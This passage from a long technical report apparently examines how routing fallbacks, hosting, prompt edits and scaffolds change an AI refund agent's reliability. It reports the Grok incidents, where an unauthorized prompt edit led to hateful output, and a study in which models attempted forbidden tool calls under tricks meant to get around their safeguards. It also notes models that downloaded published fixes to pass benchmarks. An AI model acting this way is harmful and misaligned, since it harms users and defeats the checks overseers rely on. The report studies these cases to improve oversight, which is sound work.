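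The shop's own instructions can also trigger a refusal. Anthropic warns that asking for the model's reasoning in an output field or a tool's input can set off the reasoning classifier, which has no recommended fallback. If the shop added a "reasoning" field to its refund tool to improve its records, the agent could stop working. The model in the shop's manifest, Claude Sonnet 5, isn't on Anthropic's list of models with these classifiers, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 is. A routine upgrade would therefore introduce another way for the agent to refuse or switch models.

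*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) described the rules for developers on June 9, and they have changed several times since.

| | At launch, June 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal categories for developers | Cybersecurity, biology, reasoning extraction | The same three, plus frontier model development and general harms |
| Fallback model in the apps | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 for biology and chemistry, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity |
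| Fallback model for developers | Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's recommended model for the category, or up to three permitted models that the developer names |
| Block before any output, when streaming | No event marks the switch | A `fallback` block comes first |
| Charge for a block before any output | None | Charged for biology, frontier development and reasoning extraction |

Anthropic also updated the biology classifier on August 6. The change reached Anthropic's own platforms first and was to reach Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's later, so for a time the same request could trigger a fallback on one platform but not on another. Anthropic does not give fallback rates from before or after the update. Fallback models also have their own fallbacks. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 passes some biology requests to Opus 5, and both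 pass some cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8.

One published figure suggests that fallbacks can be common in specialized work. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI reports in a footnote to *Kimi K3* that Fable 5 hit fallbacks on 35% of the tasks in one of its evaluations, and that this may have lowered Fable's score. Moonshot sells a competing model, and the evaluation included programming for graphics cards, so the figure is weak evidence of how often fallbacks would occur in refund work. Because of the fallbacks, Fable's listed score partly reflects another model's work.

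### OpenAI's rerouting from GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI introduced a similar safeguard in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that classifiers look for suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which has weaker cybersecurity skills. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic.

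The checks applied to whole accounts, so one suspicious-looking task could change the model behind a user's later, unrelated work. An affected user could regain GPT-5.3-Codex by joining the Trusted Access for Cyber program, which involves identity verification. OpenAI acknowledged that its classifiers might flag legitimate activity, even activity unrelated to cybersecurity. As of June 2026, its page still described a plan to check individual requests instead in most cases.

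OpenAI rerouted some users from GPT-5.3-Codex to another model before it had a reliable way to notify them. In the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, one user complained of "false triggers about cybersecurity" and quoted a message in which OpenAI promised to add notices to all its Codex products. When OpenAI wrote *Cyber Safety*, only an alpha version of its command-line tool showed these notices, and the other products were due to follow within days. API request logs also showed the name of the responding model. Neither source gives the number of users wrongly rerouted, and the thread is only anecdotal evidence.

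The same user quoted a different rule for businesses that rent the model, under which OpenAI could temporarily revoke access and return the error `cyber_policy` if suspicious activity exceeded a threshold. An error is better for a reliability record than a silent switch, because the agent stops and someone has to find out why.

### A small change in the average

Suppose the shop's usual model gets 1% of refunds wrong, whatever the type, and the fallback model gets 3% wrong. If 5% of refunds go to the fallback model, the overall error rate is

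0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 3% = 1.1%.

In 1,000 refunds, the shop would expect 11 errors instead of 10, which nobody would notice. But the error rate has tripled for refunds that trigger a fallback. If those refunds all come from customers returning garden chemicals, the whole increase affects those customers.

Detecting this from the production log would take a long time. Only 50 of the 1,000 refunds went to the fallback model, and at a 3% error rate there is a 22% chance that all 50 were correct (0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22). Collecting the 299 correct fallback refunds needed to show an error rate below 1% would take about 6,000 refunds in total. Replaying old requests directly on the fallback model would be much faster.

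The average also depends on the classifier. If a classifier update raised the share of refunds that fall back from 5% to 20%, the overall error rate would be 1.4%, even though neither model had changed. If the provider rerouted the shop's whole account to the fallback model, the error rate would be 3%.

This calculation needs the share of refunds affected, not the share of model calls. As with Anthropic's misrouted requests, the chance of being affected grows with the number of calls. If each refund took ten calls, and each call had an independent 5% chance of setting off the classifier, about 40% of refunds would be affected. In practice the triggers probably cluster, because the text that set off the classifier stays in the conversation.

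### One set of weights, many hosts

When several companies host the same open weights, the model's name can predict little about performance. He et al. compared hosts for six open models, sending each request to a chosen host with fallbacks turned off. On a short math test, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy ranged from 40% to 75% across 11 hosts. On a simple classification test, all nine hosts they measured scored 100%. In larger tests, one host of the same model was close to the others on general knowledge but far behind on multi-step reasoning. So a host's good record on one kind of task didn't carry over to another.

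More expensive hosts were consistently faster, but price had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.05). The cheapest acceptable host also changed in 4 of 17 cases over the first 13 days and in 2 of 18 over the next 30 days, mostly because of availability but occasionally because quality fell.

A business may not know which host it is using. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts, mainly favors cheaper ones by default, so a price cut by another host could move the shop's agent there. For agents, OpenRouter also offers "Exacto" endpoints, which favor hosts with better tool calling. In *Provider Variance*, Clark (2025) reports that hosts differ considerably more in how often and how accurately their models call tools than standard benchmarks suggest. Clark writes for OpenRouter, which had not published the full data. He also notes that scores for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b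 varied widely between hosts days after its release but much less a month later, as hosts improved their software.

### The Kimi vendor verifier

Moonshot AI built a test for this problem after users reported odd benchmark scores for its open Kimi models. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many of the reports to wrong sampling settings, such as temperature. But the company also tested various hosts and found widespread differences from its own service.

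The test replays a fixed set of requests on a host and compares the host's tool calls with those from Moonshot's service. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, an adaptation with 2,000 requests, reports two main measures:

- *Trigger similarity* measures whether the host's model calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's. Precision P is the share of the host's tool calls that came on requests where Moonshot's model also called a tool. Recall R is the share of Moonshot's tool calls that the host matched. The score is F1 = 2PR/(P + R).
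- *Schema accuracy* is the share of the host's tool calls whose arguments fit the format that the tool declares.

Neither measure tests whether an action is correct. A $450 refund for a $45 kettle would still fit the required format. The rough passing score of 0.73 for trigger similarity is also lenient. A host with precision and recall of 0.73 would miss 27% of the tool calls that Moonshot's model made. Some of those misses would be normal variation between runs, but the shop couldn't assume from a pass that its 1% error rate still held.

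Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) describes performance as inconsistent across hosts. The blogger smitchaudhary reports that early similarity scores were as low as about 50% and that results later improved.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how such gaps can arise without anyone altering the weights. A developer ran Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, and got 218 valid tool calls from about 4,000 requests. Moonshot's own service had produced 1,286. The developer found three causes:

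1. Kimi's *chat template*, the file that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads, needed an option called `add_generation_prompt` to mark the start of the assistant's turn. For security reasons, vLLM passed on only options that the template function declared explicitly, and this one wasn't declared. The model saw no sign that it was its turn and often carried on with plain text.
2. vLLM converted empty messages into a list, which the template then pasted into the prompt as literal text.
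3. Kimi's tool-call IDs should look like `functions.search:2`. When the model wrote `search:2` instead, often after seeing that form earlier in the conversation, vLLM's parser failed and discarded a valid call. Moonshot's service avoids this by correcting old IDs before the model reads them.

Moonshot fixed the template, and the developer proposed changes to vLLM. Results improved a lot after the template fixes but were still well below those of Moonshot's service.

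| | Moonshot's service | vLLM before | vLLM after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls attempted | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Calls that failed the format check | 0 | 30 | 318 |
| Valid calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |
| Schema accuracy | 100% | 88% | 76% |

Elsewhere, the same account gives 971 valid calls and 316 failures after the fixes. Trigger similarity reached 0.84. Schema accuracy fell from 88% to 76% even though valid calls more than quadrupled, because the broken version had rarely attempted a tool call. The share of requests that completed was also a poor guide, since it was 99.9% after the repair and the broken version had returned about as many responses.

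Many of the remaining failures were calls to tools that the current request didn't offer, the same mistake that Jang and colleagues saw more often after quantizing Gemma. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component that restricts the model to the tools offered, but vLLM had no such component. A company that moved its agent from Moonshot to a vLLM host would lose a protection it may never have known about. The company's manifest should include the template's revision, since the template can change while the weights' hash stays the same.

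Hosts don't always differ noticeably. Jess Wang (2026) compared Kimi K3 on Moonshot's service and on Fireworks, another host, in a web-design task. The difference in visual similarity was −0.004, with a 95% interval from −0.058 to 0.054. That result covers one task and doesn't extend to tool calls. A host may also be running a different model altogether. *Forty Questions* (2026) identified an endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick as Gemma 4. A later section covers tests for this.

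### What to log for each action

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, propose treating a hosted model as a "service object", defined by the model variant, the provider, the time and several other properties, including the interface and the context limit. The authors work for a company that measures such services, but the idea suits a reliability record. For every model call that leads to a refund, the shop should log:

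- the model it requested, the model that answered and the host;
- the router's version and choice, or the reason for a fallback;
- every attempt, including refusals, with the settings used for each;
- the time, and which call proposed the payment.

Existing tools can do much of this. The economics exam study *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) recorded which provider served each answer from an open model. Inspect, the evaluation software described in UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, records which model was requested and which responded for each call. It also totals the fallbacks in each task, including those of subagents, which are helper agents that a main agent calls. That total matters because, as Bricken and colleagues point out, only the agent that receives a refusal switches models. One refund could therefore involve a main agent on Fable and a subagent on Opus.

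The shop should also keep the raw responses, because a log of only what the software extracted could omit the reason for a switch to a fallback. UK AISI states that Anthropic's service doesn't report the refusal category when a fallback succeeds, but Anthropic documents a field for it. The shop should also label refusals separately, because Inspect by default typically scores them as zero, the same as failed tasks.

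### Certifying a composite

The shop can treat a routed system as one agent with one record if it knows every path a request can take and has evidence for each. Let qₖ be the share of refunds that take path k, and rₖ the error rate on that path. The overall error rate is

r = q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + … + qₙrₙ.

If the error rate on every path is below the shop's limit, the overall rate is below it too, regardless of what share of requests each path handles. The shop can then accept a classifier update that sends more refunds to the fallback model, provided that it tested each model on all the types of refund that might reach it. If one path exceeds the limit, the overall rate may still pass, but only while the shares stay the same. Any change to the router, the classifier or the mix of requests would then invalidate the certificate. Even while the certificate was valid, customers on the weak path would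 face an error rate above the limit.

A task that changes models halfway follows a different path from one that a single model completes. Anthropic has the second model continue from the first one's partial text when streaming is on, but start without it when streaming is off. Developers must also drop certain unfinished work from before the handoff, including calls to their own tools. If the shop's scaffold had already carried out a dropped refund call, the second model might issue the same refund again. Testing each model on complete refunds wouldn't reveal this duplication.

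The paths also have to stay fixed. Anthropic's default routing can change, because the company keeps the list of routes on its servers and can revise its recommendations. Naming the fallback models avoids that problem, and Anthropic suggests it for "pinning a model your application has qualified". But if the named model is overloaded, the shop gets a refusal, so it needs a plan for that too.

For open models, He and colleagues propose FACET, a system that certifies each host separately for each type of task. It sends requests to a trusted host until a cheaper one has passed, and it withdraws a host's certificate if the host later gets worse. Their simpler method picks hosts from earlier measurements. In all nine cases they could compare, the host it chose was still acceptable later, but "acceptable" allowed a loss of 5 points, which is far too loose for the shop.

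It would be easier for the shop to name one host, leave fallbacks off and send every refused request to an employee. The agent's record then covers a single model, and the $200 permission applies only to refunds that this model completes.

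## Edits to the system prompt and default settings

A company that keeps the same model and host can still change its agent's behavior by editing one sentence of the system prompt. Its suppliers can also change the agent's behavior, because the software an agent runs on often has its own prompt and default settings. These edits need no new weights and take effect on the next request, so they are easy to treat as less serious than a software release.

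### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints that its coding agent, Claude Code, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problem to three changes in the software around the model. The changes didn't affect the endpoint that businesses pay to use, but they did reach the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents. A shop that had built its refund agent with that kit could therefore have been affected too.

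| Change | Shipped | Undone | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

*Reasoning effort* is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers or acts. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that Claude Code seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic made medium the default, announced the change in a dialog box and later made the setting more visible, but most users stayed on medium. One developer wrote on Hacker News that he had noticed the change only when quality "nosedived" and he lost about a day of work.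 Anthropic now calls the change the wrong tradeoff.

Anthropic meant the March 26 change to save money for users who returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so the model can see why it made earlier edits. The change was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when the user came back, but a bug made the software do so on every later turn as well, keeping only the latest block. Claude became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) similarly found that keeping earlier reasoning improved small models' results by about 2% to 5% on tool-use tasks with several turns.

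Opus 4.7 was wordier than its predecessor, so on April 16 Anthropic added two sentences to the system prompt telling it to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing found no regressions. During the later investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure each one's effect, a method called *ablation*. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

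That figure is weak evidence on its own, since Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or give a margin of error. Liu and colleagues found that changing only the random seed could move a multi-turn score by about 3%. An evaluator needs about 3,700 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop in success rate from 70% to 67%. But a drop that size would matter to the shop, whose agent gets only 1% of refunds wrong.

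Anthropic's checks failed to prevent the three problems for different reasons. Its tests detected the drop in performance from lower effort, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. The deletion bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions. Many employees were also using builds that differed from the public one. The tests of the brevity instruction were too narrow. Because each change reached different users at different times, the complaints were initially hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

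Users had complained for weeks before Anthropic published this account on April 23. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that the company had at first implied nothing was wrong.

Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It has built tools for reviewing and auditing prompt changes, and instructions meant for one model should now reach only that model. Anthropic will add a waiting period, more evaluations and a gradual rollout for changes that might make the agent less capable, and more of its employees will use the exact public build.

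Even with better testing, customers may not know when a prompt changes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) quotes a commenter who wanted Anthropic to announce such edits because it had published benchmark results from an older prompt. It also relays a Reddit user's claim that the brevity instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. A customer who logs the full text sent to the model could check this.

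### One user's session logs

In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026), a heavy user of Claude Code, analyzed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls from before and after the March changes (January 30 to April 1). InfoQ credits an audit with the same totals to Stella Laurenzo. Until February 12, Claude read 6.6 files for each edit it made. The ratio fell to 2.8 over the next three weeks and to 2.0 between March 8 and March 23. Over the same periods, the share of edits to files that Claude had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 24.2% and then 33.7%.

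The timing doesn't fit Anthropic's explanation well, because most of the fall came before March 4. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, replying on Hacker News as bcherny, said that on February 9, after the launch of Opus 4.6, Claude Code began letting the model decide how long to think. New weights and a new default therefore arrived at nearly the same time, and the analysis doesn't separate their effects. It also covers only the first week of the deletion bug and ends before the brevity instruction.

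benvanik linked the decline to a setting that hid Claude's reasoning, but Cherny replied that the setting affected only the display. The analysis has other weaknesses too. Claude wrote it, the logs come from four of one user's projects, and most of the January data is missing. The user also went from running one to three sessions at once to running more than five or ten, so the work itself changed. A script for catching Claude when it stopped too early fired 173 times after March 8 and never before, but benvanik wrote the script in response to those failures.

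The logs are good evidence that Claude's working habits changed on these projects, but only weak evidence of why. The shop could track a similar ratio, such as order lookups per refund, without knowing which refunds were wrong.

### Two Grok incidents in 2025

Prompt changes had more visible effects on Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. In a statement reprinted by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorization at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on May 14, 2025. The edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. xAI did not publish the inserted text, name the person responsible or say how long the edit was in place. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* puts it at several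 hours.

Whoever made the edit had bypassed xAI's review process for prompts. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, block unreviewed edits and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Less than two months later, Grok's instructions changed again. According to xAI's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a code update at about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7 restored deprecated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Using ablations, xAI traced the behavior to three lines. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human" while being engaging. xAI concluded that these lines made Grok put engagement above its core values and reinforce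 hate speech already present in a thread.

In both cases, xAI blamed the instructions and did not report changing the model's weights, though outsiders can't confirm its account. The July incident shows that reviewing edits to a prompt file isn't enough, because other code can add text to the prompt, so the hash check described earlier should cover the complete instructions that reach the model.

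### How sensitive agents are to wording

Controlled tests can isolate the effect of a few sentences in a system prompt. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models simulated tools and asked them to do things they shouldn't, such as retrieve patients' records. Most of the requests used tricks to get around the models' safeguards. One version of the system prompt had no added instructions, another ended with three sentences telling the model to check authorization before calling a tool, and a third ended with three sentences telling it to call tools proactively. The table shows the share of runs in which the model attempted no forbidden call.

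| Model | No addition | Check authorization | Use tools proactively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

The authorization warning raised the share by 15 to 42 points. Some of these differences reflect how often a model used tools at all, since a model that makes no calls can't make a forbidden one. When asked to use tools more, DeepSeek made fewer calls, an average of 1.8 per run instead of 3.4, which explains most of its odd result. An edit that works as intended on some models can therefore have the opposite effect on another.

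The researchers also tested legitimate requests, which are closer to the shop's ordinary work. Forbidden calls occurred in 1.8% of runs without an addition and in 7.7% of runs with the encouragement to use tools. A sentence meant to make the refund agent more thorough could similarly lead it to take actions nobody requested.

Prompt edits can also improve an agent considerably. Liu and colleagues added a few instructions about multi-turn work to a benchmark's prompt, and one small Qwen model improved at least as much as such models typically do from further training.

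Some earlier studies exaggerated sensitivity to wording because of how they scored answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 prompt templates on seven models and six benchmarks. On one multiple-choice test, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model graded the answers by meaning, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

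A stable average can hide changes on individual questions. When people graded a sample of the answers, only 73% of questions had the same result under all 12 templates. Hua and colleagues consider that high agreement, but the result still depended on the wording for about a quarter of the questions. These were single questions, not agent tasks, so the share could be different for refund tasks.

For coding agents, the choice of model seems to matter more than the prompt. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared agents on 500 tasks. When the same model ran in two frameworks with different prompts, the outcomes matched on 85% to 93% of tasks. When different models ran in the same framework, they matched on 47% to 88%. Prompts also had less influence on stronger models. The frameworks differ in more than their prompts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a prompt edit.

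### Prompts written for a particular model

Developers adjust a prompt to the behavior of the model they are using. When Claude Code adopted Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, "MUST" became "should" in its instructions and "NEVER" gained exceptions, according to *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025). Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company later removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations.

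One of the deleted rules was that Claude should write no comments in code by default. Older models often wrote incorrect comments, so Anthropic accepted that the rule would sometimes be wrong. Newer models can judge when a comment is useful, and for them the rule mainly causes conflicts with users who want comments. Anthropic replaced it with an instruction to match the surrounding code.

Older models still need a longer system prompt than newer ones. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic's Cat Wu explains that Claude Code now uses a different system prompt for each model. Thariq Shihipar adds that early models benefited from many examples, while newer ones do better without them.

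If the shop changes the weights but keeps its prompt, it may be running the new model with instructions written to correct the old model's faults. It's unclear how much harm this does. Anthropic reports no loss from cutting the prompt, but it doesn't report a gain. Its view that the old rules held newer models back comes partly from reading its own staff's transcripts.

Studies that move prompts between models have had mixed results:

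- *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) moved prompts optimized for one model to others. Accuracy rose in 31 of 49 pairs and fell in 16. The prompt that most improved its own model made five of the seven others worse.
- In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), borrowed prompts lowered accuracy by only 1.4% on average, but about 10% of individual answers changed.
- *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) found that shortened prompts usually worked on other models, though one failed on all five it was tried on.

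An old prompt will often work with new weights, but a team can't assume it will. The team should test the new model with both the old prompt and a prompt revised for that model. If it tests only the revised prompt, it won't know whether the weights or the wording caused any change.

### Grading an edit

The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect.

| Edit | Size | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
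| Claude Code, July 2026 | Over 80% of the prompt removed | No measurable loss on coding evaluations |
| Claude Code, April 2026 | Two sentences added | 3% drop on one evaluation |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | One default lowered | Enough complaints for Anthropic to reverse it |
| Grok, July 2025 | Three lines identified as the cause | Antisemitic and pro-Nazi posts |
| Authorization warning in *Mind the GAP* | Three sentences added | 15 to 42 points more runs without a forbidden call |

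These cases overstate the danger of a typical small edit, because companies rarely publish investigations of small edits that had no effect. Most rewordings probably leave the average almost unchanged, as Hua and colleagues found, but the shop still can't approve an edit just because it is short.

Grading an edit by what it affects is more useful. Settings such as reasoning effort need their own grade because they can affect every decision the agent makes.

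| What the edit touches | Example for the refund agent | What the shop should do |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Keep emails under 100 words | Replay a sample of old requests, and check the refunds as well as the emails |
| Policy | Accept returns for 14 days instead of 30 | Update the correct answers for old requests, then retest the affected ones |
| Authority | Pay without asking when a claim seems genuine | Require approval for every refund until the agent passes a new test |
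| Reasoning effort | Change from high to medium | Retest all types of refund |

The grade indicates how much damage a mistake could do and where to look first, but it doesn't show that a format edit is safe. Anthropic's brevity instruction concerned only the length of the text, yet it appears to have made the code worse. Two of the three lines that xAI blamed were about tone and style.

A supplier can also change what an agent is allowed to do by changing a default setting. Willison (2026) reports that auto mode, in which users don't have to approve each action, became the default in Claude Code for Pro, Max and Team plans. The shop's manifest should record such defaults, along with the reasoning effort that its software sends.

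Even with the authorization warning, the models that Cartagena and Teixeira tested attempted a forbidden call in 5% to 62% of runs, so the shop's $200 limit belongs in the payment software as well as the prompt.

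## Changes to the scaffold, tools and guardrails

Developers rewrite the rest of the scaffold just as often as the system prompt. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a count of more than two releases a day for popular coding scaffolds. Most of these changes are to prompts, tools and how the scaffold trims a long conversation. A release could therefore change how the refund agent works while its model, host and written instructions stay the same.

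### What the scaffold controls

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) divides the scaffold's loop into three procedures. C builds the context, U carries out the model's action and records the result, and T decides when to stop. The model cannot use anything that C leaves out, and its output has no effect until U turns it into a valid action. An edit to any of the three can therefore change a refund.

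The amount of text that C adds varies widely. At every step, Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of system prompt and tool definitions, while OpenCode sends 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent, which offers a single command-line tool, sends 800. C can also leave out something the model needs. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) inspected 237 runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in a scaffold called Nanobot. In 38 of them, Nanobot had replaced a tool's result with a notice before the model had read it. The Claude Code bug that deleted earlier reasoning was similar. If the refund agent lost the result of an order lookup this way, it would have to repeat the lookup or guess the kettle's price.

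Parsing problems arise when the model writes a tool call in a form that the scaffold doesn't accept. Wang and colleagues built a scaffold in which they could change one mechanism at a time. In one version, the model had to search for a tool and then run it through a general command named `tool_call`. In 95 of 96 runs on clinical calculations, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B found tools but then called them by their own names, and the scaffold rejected those calls. The model scored the same as before but used three times as many tokens.

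If fixed code handles retries and other routine steps, an agent's good record may be mostly due to that code. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examined a test in which agents download many pages of trade data from an unreliable service. The original scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. When the researchers made the models handle these steps and compared the submitted records with the correct ones, scores ranged from 0.974 out of 1 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two older open models. Both changes were needed to tell the models apart, because all the models they compared under the original scaffold had submitted identical data.

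A record like the first one would probably still be valid after a change of model, but not after a change of scaffold. Retry code can also cause errors. If the shop's payment service times out after paying a customer, a scaffold that simply repeats the call will pay them twice.

Summarizing matters only in long tasks. Many scaffolds ask the model to summarize the older part of a conversation when it approaches the model's text limit. Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated hospital and insurance websites, with the limit set low so that summarizing would happen often. When they switched summarizing off, Qwen's history exceeded the limit in 67 of 72 runs, and its success rate fell from 44% to about 5%. In ordinary scaffolds at the models' normal limits, summarizing happened in only 2% to 5% of runs. If none of the refund conversations in the shop's log were long enough to be summarized,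 the shop has little reason to retest refunds after changing the summarizer.

A scaffold's stopping rules can make an agent fail a task it would have completed if allowed to continue. Liu and Han found that when a reply from Qwen3.8-27B reached the maximum length, Claude Code asked the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. On one set of tasks, 34 OpenCode attempts ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed. Replies reached the limit in 52 Claude Code attempts, but only one of those attempts ended there.

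In the medical tests, scaffolds often differed more in whether the agent answered than in how good its answers were. For the same model, the share of runs with an answer differed between scaffolds by up to 54 percentage points on clinical calculations and questions about patients' histories. On questions answered under every scaffold, scores differed by 2 to 6 points in eight of ten comparisons. The shop should therefore log requests the agent abandoned as well as refunds it got wrong.

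### Large gaps and small ones

Researchers disagree about how much the choice of scaffold matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks it often matters more than the choice between models of similar ability. The paper collects published results in which the model stayed the same and the scaffold changed. The tests below involve repairing software or completing tasks on a command line.

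| Test | Model | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% (SEAL) | 55.4% (Claude Code) |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% (HAL Generalist) | 68% (SWE-Agent) |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | GPT-5 Medium | 12% (HAL Generalist) | 46% (SWE-Agent) |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | GPT-5.4 | 69.7% (original scaffold) | 77.0% (after automatic tuning) |

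They also ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 software repair tasks, testing each combination twice. Moving from the most basic scaffold to the fullest raised the success rate by 8.5 to 13.0 percentage points, while changing the model within a scaffold shifted it by only 2.5 to 5.0. On average, the variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models.

Yao and colleagues tested a wider range of office, data and software work, with seven scaffolds, ten models and 274 general tasks. For nine of the models, the best and worst scaffolds were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart. For Qwen3.8-27B the gap was 39.2 points, from 65.1 in OpenCode to 25.9 in Goose. In Goose, Qwen often tried to open files with a tool that Goose didn't have, while other models used the command line.

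Liu and Han, by contrast, found that changing the scaffold switched about as many tasks between pass and fail as rerunning the same agent. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on 45 hard software repairs. Rerunning an unchanged agent switched a median of 13% of tasks, as did swapping the scaffold, while swapping the model switched 26%. Four of the models also attempted 445 mostly easier repairs. In eight of the twelve comparisons between two scaffolds on those repairs, the 90% interval excluded any difference larger than 5 points.

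Even so, some scaffolds suited particular models much better than others. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, probably in part because of the cut-off replies. It scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks.

Several differences in study design help explain the dispute. Yao and colleagues ran each combination once, so their gaps include random variation between runs. Comparing the best and worst of seven results also tends to select the luckiest and unluckiest runs. Liu and Han's results show how misleading one run can be. In their first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, which would have been statistically significant on its own. No difference was significant over both runs together.

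The scaffolds also differed in quality. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left retries, summarizing and error recovery out of their basic scaffold, while their fullest one had all of these plus a check after every step. Their experiment therefore measures the combined effect of those features, which is probably larger than the effect of a routine update. Liu and Han compared three finished products. They also cite a study by Zheng and colleagues in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a full one. Internet access can also distort results. In Liu and Han's early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts, so the researchers discarded those runs and blocked the network.

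The ratio of 7.8 is also less informative than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues chose three models that were nearly tied on a leaderboard, which kept the variance between models small. If rerunning an agent changes the outcome of 7% to 13% of tasks, as Liu and Han's results suggest, then noise alone would produce a variance of about 1.2 to 2.2 between three equally good models in an experiment of this size. The measured variance between models was 2.37, so most of it could be noise. The variance between scaffolds was 18.48, far too large for noise to explain.

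The shop is more likely to update its current scaffold than to replace it. The limited evidence on updates suggests that they have little effect on average scores. Liu and Han cite Ben Sghaier and colleagues, who tested 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold with a fixed model and found no significant gain in score, though token use nearly doubled. In Liu and Han's own check, Claude Opus 5 scored within one task of its usual result on the 45 hard repairs when run with a year-old release of Claude Code.

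These tests can't show that an update is safe for the shop. A comparison on 45 tasks detects a 13-point difference only about half the time, and one on 445 tasks reliably detects only differences of about 5 points or more. Neither would have detected an update that raised the shop's error rate from 1% to 3%.

### Dividing up the variation

A test that runs every model in every scaffold several times can separate the sources of variation. Wang and colleagues write each score as

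score = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + ε,

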